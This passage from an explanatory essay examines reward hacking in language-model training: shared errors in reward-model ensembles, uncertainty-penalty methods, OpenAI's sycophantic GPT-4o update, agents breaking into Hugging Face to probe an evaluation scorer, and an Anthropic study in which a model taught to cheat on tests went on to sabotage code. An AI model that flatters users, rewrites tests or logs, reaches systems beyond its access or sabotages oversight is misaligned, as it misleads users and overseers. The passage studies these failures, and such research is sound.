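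Ensembles benefited from this variety. On a task of summarising online posts, a larger reward model compared optimised summaries with the starting model's. Summaries optimised against a single reward model won 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble that shared one original model and 90 per cent for an ensemble built on five different original models.

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share their mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the responses worse.

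### When every model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that ensembles did not prevent:

- When the reward was helpfulness, about half of the responses turned into lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the responses in the training data.
- When the reward was the quality of summaries, the summaries doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied twice as much text from the original.
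- When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which avoids getting any wrong.

Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits. Some exaggerate a pattern in the data, since annotators did slightly prefer longer summaries. The lists are harder to explain this way, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The reward models seem to have extrapolated in the same wrong direction, though no human taught them to. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for responses unlike the training data, and reinforcement learning produces more and more such responses.

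An error shared by every reward model in an ensemble is the practical counterpart of a hypothesis missing from the class. Each model represents one account of what people want. If all of them favor lists, even when a list is a poor answer, the ensemble in effect assigns that possibility a probability of zero. The models then agree, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about the list. The travel assistant didn't ask about a dangerous airline for a similar reason, since it considered only price and duration.

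The practical case is easier to repair, because a neural network can still learn that lists are sometimes bad if annotators compare enough of them. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the ensemble's agreement suggests there isn't one.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error shared by every reward model in an ensemble. Suppose every model gives lists two extra points. Lists may be two points better, or every model may overrate them by two. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

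They also show how little additional models help. If *J* models have errors with variance *σ*² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging four reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single model's. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real models reduced it only as much as about 1.5 independent models would. If the correlation between the models' errors stayed the same, even an unlimited number of models would reduce the variance no more than 1.8 independent ones would.

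Newer and more varied models also make shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model, because weaker models may also have outvoted the best one. The models answered questions rather than scoring other models' responses, but a panel of AI judges could fail in the same way.

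### Penalising uncertainty

The largest recent improvement comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), in which an agent discounts rewards when its value estimates disagree or when annotators give conflicting ratings. Compared with nine other methods, including some that use ensembles, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent. It also kept safety violations close to zero when Singha added 10 to 30 per cent noise to the ratings.

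Those results come from grid worlds and simulated walking robots, with simulated annotators. The method also assumes that the reward error stays within a bound that depends on the measured uncertainty. A shared error breaks this assumption, because the estimates and the annotators can all agree even when the error is large.

A small test with language models shows a much smaller benefit. Afrin and Shihab had a weak language model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions, then used five reward models to pick one answer per question. Since the answers could be checked exactly, the true reward did not depend on another model's opinion. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 questions:

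| How the system chose an answer | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Average of five | 12 |
| Lowest of five | 13 |
| Average minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |

A difference of one question is well within chance, so this result doesn't show that penalising uncertainty beats a plain average. All the methods missed most of the questions that had a correct answer available. The answers came from a single weak model, and only 3 per cent of them were right, so a stronger model might give a different result.

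An alternative is to penalise unfamiliar responses directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward for responses whose internal features are unlike those of the starting model's responses. This does not require the reward models to disagree, so it could catch a mistake they all share if the response is unusual enough. It would not catch a mistake in a response that resembles the starting model's, such as a single flattering reply.

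For many tasks, outside evidence is itself uncertain. Afrin and Shihab kept two reward models from different families out of their ensembles to serve as independent checks. The two models ranked answers fairly similarly on mathematics (correlation 0.42) but tended to disagree on open-ended prompts (−0.21), so the verdict on an ensemble could depend on which model was used to check it.

### Failures in deployed systems and production training

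No known deployed system runs an assistance game. Developers train current assistants on fixed reward signals, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts into human comparisons, AI judges' verdicts and automatic checks such as software tests. Failures of these systems therefore show how proxies fail, but not how a system that was uncertain about people's values would perform.

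The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI described it in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

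In value learning terms, training on the new signal assumed a wrong observation model, in which a user's approval in the moment was evidence that a reply was good for her. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users also missed the problem. Their results looked positive, and none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

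OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The failure was short because many people could see its effects and the company still had the previous model. Nothing in the system's training would have corrected the flattery. A training signal that made replies slightly worse in a way users enjoyed and never complained about might have stayed in use much longer.

More capable systems can also interfere with their own scoring. Wang and colleagues describe models that rewrite tests or tamper with logs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

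An Anthropic study from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, provides stronger evidence for the catastrophic view. The researchers told an experimental model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail.

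Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that no one had rewarded. When the researchers had it work on their own project's code, it attempted sabotage about 12 per cent of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

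The study shows that harm can spread well beyond the original flaw in the reward, but not how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks. In another version, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The faulty tests were the same in both versions, so measuring the error in the reward would not have predicted which model would sabotage code.
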